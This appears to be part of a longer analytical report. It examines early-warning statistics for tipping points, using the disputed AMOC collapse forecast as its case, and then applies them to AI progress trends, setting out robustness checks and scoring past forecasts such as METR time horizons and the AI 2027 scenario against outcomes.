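They then estimated a date. In their model, a control parameter moves steadily towards its critical value, and α is proportional to the square root of the distance left. With their estimate of the starting conditions, the indicators should change as follows:

| Share of the way to the tipping point | Variance relative to the start | Autocorrelation from month to month |
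|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.88 |
| 94% | 4 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.97 |

Most of the rise comes near the end, so an analyst must forecast the date from the part of the curve with the weakest signal. But the square of 1/variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. Extending this line gave 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole model directly without a moving window, gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

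The interval was originally 2025 to 2095, as in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. A programming error had shifted the estimate by eight years, according to *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024), an archive of the revised code. The journal published an *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) the following August. Changing the temperature index had a much larger effect. The main index subtracts twice the global average temperature from the local temperature to remove the effect of global warming. Subtracting it once moved the date to 2123, outside the main interval.

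In the most damaging reply, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested three methods of dating a tipping point on 10,000 series simulated from a model that has none, so any date was a false alarm. The method behind the 2065 estimate gave a date every time. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of cases. A third method, which allows for changes in the random disturbances, gave one in about half, because it extends any upward slope, even one that is not statistically significant.

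A good fit did not rule out biased dates. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had checked that their model's errors followed the expected distribution. Ben-Yami and colleagues produced data from a different ocean model, for which the method gave biased dates, and found that these data passed the same visual check about as well.

The early temperature records also have gaps, and the methods for filling them smooth out fluctuations, so the variance can appear to rise simply because later measurements are more complete. Among the datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, the variance rose over the whole period only in the one that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used. With the same index but other datasets, the estimated date ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they carried the known uncertainties through the calculation, the range was from 2050 to infinity.

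They consider it much easier to detect a loss of stability than to predict a date of collapse, so they don't reject the warning signs altogether. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found a significant loss of stability in the Atlantic circulation after allowing for errors in the data. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, is more sceptical, even about detection, because variance and autocorrelation often give conflicting results and neighbouring regions show opposite trends. The predicted date of collapse therefore has little support, and whether the circulation has become less stable remains an open question.

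### What this means for short AI series

These methods need far more data than AI researchers have. The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* lists long, frequent and continuous measurements among their requirements. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) tested them on a detailed climate model. The indicators gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Even a long record may not be enough. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the usual indicators in another simulated collapse depended on the period analysed.

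A standard test for comparing two variances can reveal little from data on only a few AI models. Suppose an analyst compares the scatter around a trend in an earlier window with the scatter in a later one. Assume also that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Models in each window | Rise in variance needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4-fold |
| 10 | 3.2-fold |
| 20 | 2.2-fold |
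| 50 | 1.6-fold |

Changes in the test can easily produce a rise of this size. METR's interval covers a factor of 4.3 for the first GPT-4 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Converted to standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, these widths imply that the variance of the measurement error has roughly tripled. The scatter around the trend could therefore grow because the test is running out of hard tasks, much as better coverage raised the measured variance of ocean temperatures.

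Turning record scores into daily values by carrying each one forward artificially raises autocorrelation. A record that stands for 60 days becomes 60 identical points, so the autocorrelation is close to 1 whatever the AI systems do.

Another problem is that the theory describes a system that returns to a resting level after a disturbance, and AI capability has no such level. Some safety metrics fit the theory better, such as a misbehaviour rate that a developer pushes back down whenever it rises. A company that records this rate daily has hundreds of points a year, and could check whether the rate takes longer to recover after each new model or attack. If it does, the company would still have to rule out changes in its monitors and in how people use the system as the cause. Lohmann also warns that when conditions change quickly, a clear signal may appear only after the system has passed the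 point of no return.

### An order for the checks

An analyst who finds an acceleration, a plateau or a date when the fitted trend reaches infinity can work through seven checks. The early checks need only the existing data, and their results determine what to simulate and predict in the last two.

1. Change the window. Move the start date, then leave out the latest models. If the trend has a breakpoint, choose it again each time the data are redrawn. This exposes accelerations that depend on a convenient date. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, found that the doubling time of one of its measures had fallen from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. With the date fixed, the interval for the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. With the date chosen again in each of 1,000 redraws, it was 1.7 to 5.0 months. The weakness of this check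 is that shorter windows are noisier, so some disagreement between windows is normal.

2. Change the curve. Compare a line, a line with a break and several smooth curves by how well they predict hidden data. This exposes false ceilings, infinities whose date recedes as data arrive, and "breaks" that are really gradual bends. If all the curves predict equally well over six months, the data don't justify choosing between their long-range forecasts.

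3. Change the scale. Repeat the analysis with another reasonable unit, or replace the calendar with another measure of progress. This exposes acceleration that comes from a stretched axis. In *TasteVal*, the measure used to double every 15.7 ECI points and now doubles every 4.6. That is a 3.4-fold speed-up, compared with 4.7-fold by date, so faster general progress accounts for part of the change but not most of it. The ECI may have a stretched scale of its own, so agreement between two scales is reassuring only if they don't share the same flaw.

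4. Change the test set. Recalculate the trend with random groups of benchmarks left out. This exposes trends that depend on a few tests. Ho and colleagues did so 100 times, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, around a median of 0.54. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers report scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is under three months of progress and within what chance could produce. No selection from existing benchmarks can reveal a weakness that all of them miss.

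5. Remove influential points. Leave out each model in turn, then each company. This exposes trends that come from one wrong score or from a change of leader. A real acceleration also depends on one or two models when it begins, so failing this check means that the evidence is thin, not that the acceleration is false.

6. Simulate no change. Generate thousands of straight trends with the same release dates and measurement errors, select the records and search for a breakpoint exactly as in the real analysis, and count how often the result is at least as striking. This exposes false alarms from the search itself, and analysts could apply it to the slope ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's AECI. A second set of simulations with a planted acceleration gives the chance of missing a real one. Both depend on realistic noise, including errors that grow near the top of a test and errors that several models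 share.

7. Predict new data before seeing them. Publish a range for a named measure on a fixed date, together with the result that would count against the trend. This exposes choices made with hindsight, which every check on old data can miss. It takes patience, because forecasts from METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days differ by a factor of two, the usual error of a single horizon, only after about 13 months. By then the test may need harder tasks, so the forecaster should also state in advance how to compare the old version with the new one.

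## How earlier extrapolations compare with what happened

Several published forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates. They are good tests because nobody could adjust them to fit the results. A forecast can miss for three reasons. An extrapolation error means the analyst extended the trend wrongly, and it is the only one of the three that a better curve would fix. A measurement error means the test gave the wrong value for the metric. A proxy error means the trend and the value were right, but the metric did not represent the outcome people cared about.

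### From 50 minutes to at least 16 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. Thirteen months later, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows what 50 minutes would grow to over those 13 months at several doubling times.

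| Doubling time | Origin | Forecast for March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend since 2019, published in March 2025 | 3 hours |
| 5 months | Slow end of METR's range for 2024, published in March 2025 | 5 hours |
| 4.3 months | Trend since 2023, published in January 2026 | 7 hours |
| 3 months | Fast end of METR's range for 2024, published in March 2025 | 17 hours |

Getting from 50 minutes to 16 hours takes 4.3 doublings, or one every three months. The forecast from the seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of five and is well below the bottom of the interval.

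The change of tasks explains only part of the gap. On the enlarged set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 60 minutes, which raises the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time to 3.6 hours. The new tasks favoured stronger models, with GPT-5 gaining 55%. If Mythos Preview gained as much, the old tasks would have put it at about 10 hours, still over three times the original forecast. Most of the error came from extrapolating a six-year average rate after the pace had changed.

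A fairer test of the 4.3-month doubling trend starts from the latest leading model when METR published it, since nobody had the trend in March 2025. That model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Four months of growth at that pace gives about 10 hours, which is inside the interval for Mythos Preview, so the data don't show that this forecast was wrong.

Two people forecast Mythos Preview's time horizon from combined benchmark scores before METR published its measurement. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump in combined score into 2.86 doublings since Claude Opus 4.6, which raised that model's 12 hours to 87. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted past horizons to such scores for 14 reasoning models and predicted 16 hours. The 87-hour forecast looks like an extrapolation error, but a modest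 one on this scale, because one fewer doubling would have given 44 hours, which is inside METR's interval. METR's figure of 16 hours is a minimum, which makes Donahue's match less impressive.

### Forecasters who expected less

Cotra, who works at METR, expected that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, but withdrew that forecast in March. By then, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, four of them reliably. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic.

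Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. It reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters on the same panel predicted even lower scores.

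Todd attributes the forecasting misses to two extrapolation errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also underrated small gains when test scores were low, where going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because performance on problems with known answers seemed a poor proxy for the ability to find new insights. The proxy turned out to be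 much better than Todd expected.

Some forecasts were too high. In a survey at the start of 2025, forecasters expected AI to reach 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 81%. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

### AI 2027 against its own dates

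The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project scores its own scenario, uses a pace of 100% to mean that events moved as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario had its leading company reaching $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The gain took about six months instead of two, which is a third of the predicted pace.

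| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Company value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the forecasting model | 100% pace | 104% |
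| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 100% pace | 66% |

The September 2026 revenue figures come from Todd, and the rest come from the authors' review. Outside data also show computer use slightly behind schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that the score the scenario predicted for August 2025 on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, was reached on 3 October by a system that made ten attempts and chose among them.

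The time horizon has two scores because the original graph contained a mistake and didn't match the forecast's own model. The same measurements were on schedule compared with the model but a third too slow compared with the graph. Forecasters need to publish their numbers as well as their charts if they want to be scored fairly later.

The authors estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging across categories of prediction. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing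 power and staff to grow more slowly.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the score had improved to between 70% and 90% by August. But they had also stopped scoring the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where AI had made only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Some of the improvement therefore comes from this change, and the two scores can't show how much closer actual progress came to the predictions.

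The causes of the misses differ:

- SWE-bench Verified and revenue were extrapolation errors in opposite directions.
- The speed-up of software research from AI scored 17% in the first review, mostly because of a measurement error. As one of the authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The low score says little about how fast it has grown since.
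- Public attention to AI was the largest miss in August. The survey that the authors had chosen showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. If they are right, this was a proxy error.

The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. That was a guess about politics that no one could have made by extending a trend.

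The software speed-up may yet arrive on time. In the scenario it reaches a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, the same figure METR found at Anthropic in November. But METR measured all of Anthropic's progress, including the part from growth in computing power, which did not accelerate. Software research would therefore have had to speed up by more than 1.9 times to raise the total that much. On the other hand, METR attributes most of the gain to AI, but not all of it. On balance, this supports thezvi's reading that Anthropic is ahead of the scenario on this measure, at least for well-specified tasks.

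The forecasts moved much more than the scores did. They now concern the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April, and by August it was November 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first change partly to new models' strong performance and a faster trend on METR's new task set. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

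FutureSearch, whose forecasters had predicted slower progress from the start, notes that the scenario's authors moved towards its position during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. It also found that, after a year, many of the scenario's specific predictions were surprisingly close to what had happened.

### From benchmark hours to working hours

A correct forecast of a benchmark trend can still mislead people about real work. Naam argues this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using the internal figures mentioned earlier: 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from the benchmark trend are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

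METR had expected a gap, because the people whose work it times start without knowledge of the project. Naam estimates that this makes them take up to ten times as long. Even if the full tenfold effect applied at OpenAI, the benchmark estimate would still be more than three times too long.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The main evidence for this is OpenAI's record of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from drawing METR's success curve through them, with the bands placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

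| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon more than doubles, because the curve's slope is much shallower in October. Two bands are too few to estimate a slope reliably. If both months share one slope, as in the version that predicted best in METR's tests, both horizons double about every three and a half months.

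The benchmark trend predicts nearly the same pace. Naam uses the rule that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the 80% horizon. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which by that rule is one doubling every 3.7 months. Naam's comparison uses monthly data from June to October, which is more detailed but covers a short period, and Google has published figures for only one period. There is therefore good evidence of a large gap but only weak evidence that it is widening.

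Possible changes in the mix of tasks add more uncertainty. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 40% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they delegate. If they now delegate harder work, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

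Comparisons also depend on how success is defined. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders can't score that forecast because the definition doesn't include a success rate, so it's unclear whether a system that completes a third of day-long tasks would qualify.

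Benchmark estimates can also understate what AIs can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. METR's estimates are too low for that kind of work and too high for much of what researchers do at OpenAI. This is a proxy error, since estimates can be accurate for a benchmark's own tasks and still be wrong for other work.

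### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark fails even before anyone applies it to real work, partly because of its tasks. A program scores them, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment doesn't change while the AI works. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model in their study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

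METR accepts most of the facts. In its published answers to common questions, it says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, which usually require dealing with other people and rarely have criteria as clear as those in its tests. METR defends the trend by noting that growth is exponential in other fields too, although the horizons there have very different lengths. This answers an objection to the trend, but it doesn't justify reading the hours literally.

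Witkin's other complaints are about measurement. METR timed 140 people on HCAST, its broader collection of software tasks, and recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR says that most of these people attended leading universities. It is reasonable to use experts to measure expert working time, but three per task is a small sample, and their connections to METR may make them unusual.

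They also earned $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin sees as a reason to work slowly. But the fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average completion time. On a task that took four hours on average, someone who wasted an hour earned one extra hour's pay but could lose a bonus worth four hours' pay. The scheme may still have slowed some people down.

Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Leaving out the public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons, though Opus 4.6 was an exception. However, that check may not have excluded private tasks whose solutions are public.

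These measurement errors could make any single horizon wrong by a large factor, but Witkin doesn't show that they changed in a way that distorts the trend. Slow or unusual human testers can't easily explain why a horizon grew about twentyfold in 13 months. The complaint about realism, which describes a proxy error, is stronger.

METR's own work has moved in the same direction. Its November update includes longer tasks, which address the measurement error at the top of the old chart, and open-ended tasks that people have to judge, which address the proxy error.

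### Forecasting the outcome more directly

The AI 2027 authors responded by giving the time horizon less weight. Lifland and colleagues say that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer to forecast from coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U − 1 doubles every T months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U*, then

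wait = T · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values in August were U = 2, T = 5 months and U* = 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028.

Uplift is much closer to the outcome than a benchmark score is, but it is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4, though employees probably overestimate their own gains. With the other two values unchanged, an uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder in September 2027, and 1.04 puts it in spring 2030.
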